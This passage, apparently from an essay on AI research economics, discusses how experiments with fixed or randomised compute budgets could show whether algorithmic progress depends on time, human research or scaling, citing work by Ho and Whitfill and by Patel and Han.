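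Tracking frontier progress on a fixed training budget would help distinguish the accounts. The yearly gain would stay the same if the time account is right, shrink each year if human research drives progress, and disappear almost at once if scaling does. Compute growth would have to stop across the whole industry, since a single company short of compute could keep improving by copying its rivals.

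Even then, current measurements could hardly distinguish a 4.6-fold gain from a 7-fold one. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that wouldn't have to wait for a slowdown, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. If the teams with little compute discovered nearly as much as the others, a shortage of compute for experiments would only weakly limit algorithmic progress.

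Patel and Han found a gain of 1.57-fold a year in small training runs, which shows that some progress happens without larger runs. But research budgets were growing throughout those years, so the result can't show how much progress would continue if compute for experiments stopped growing too.
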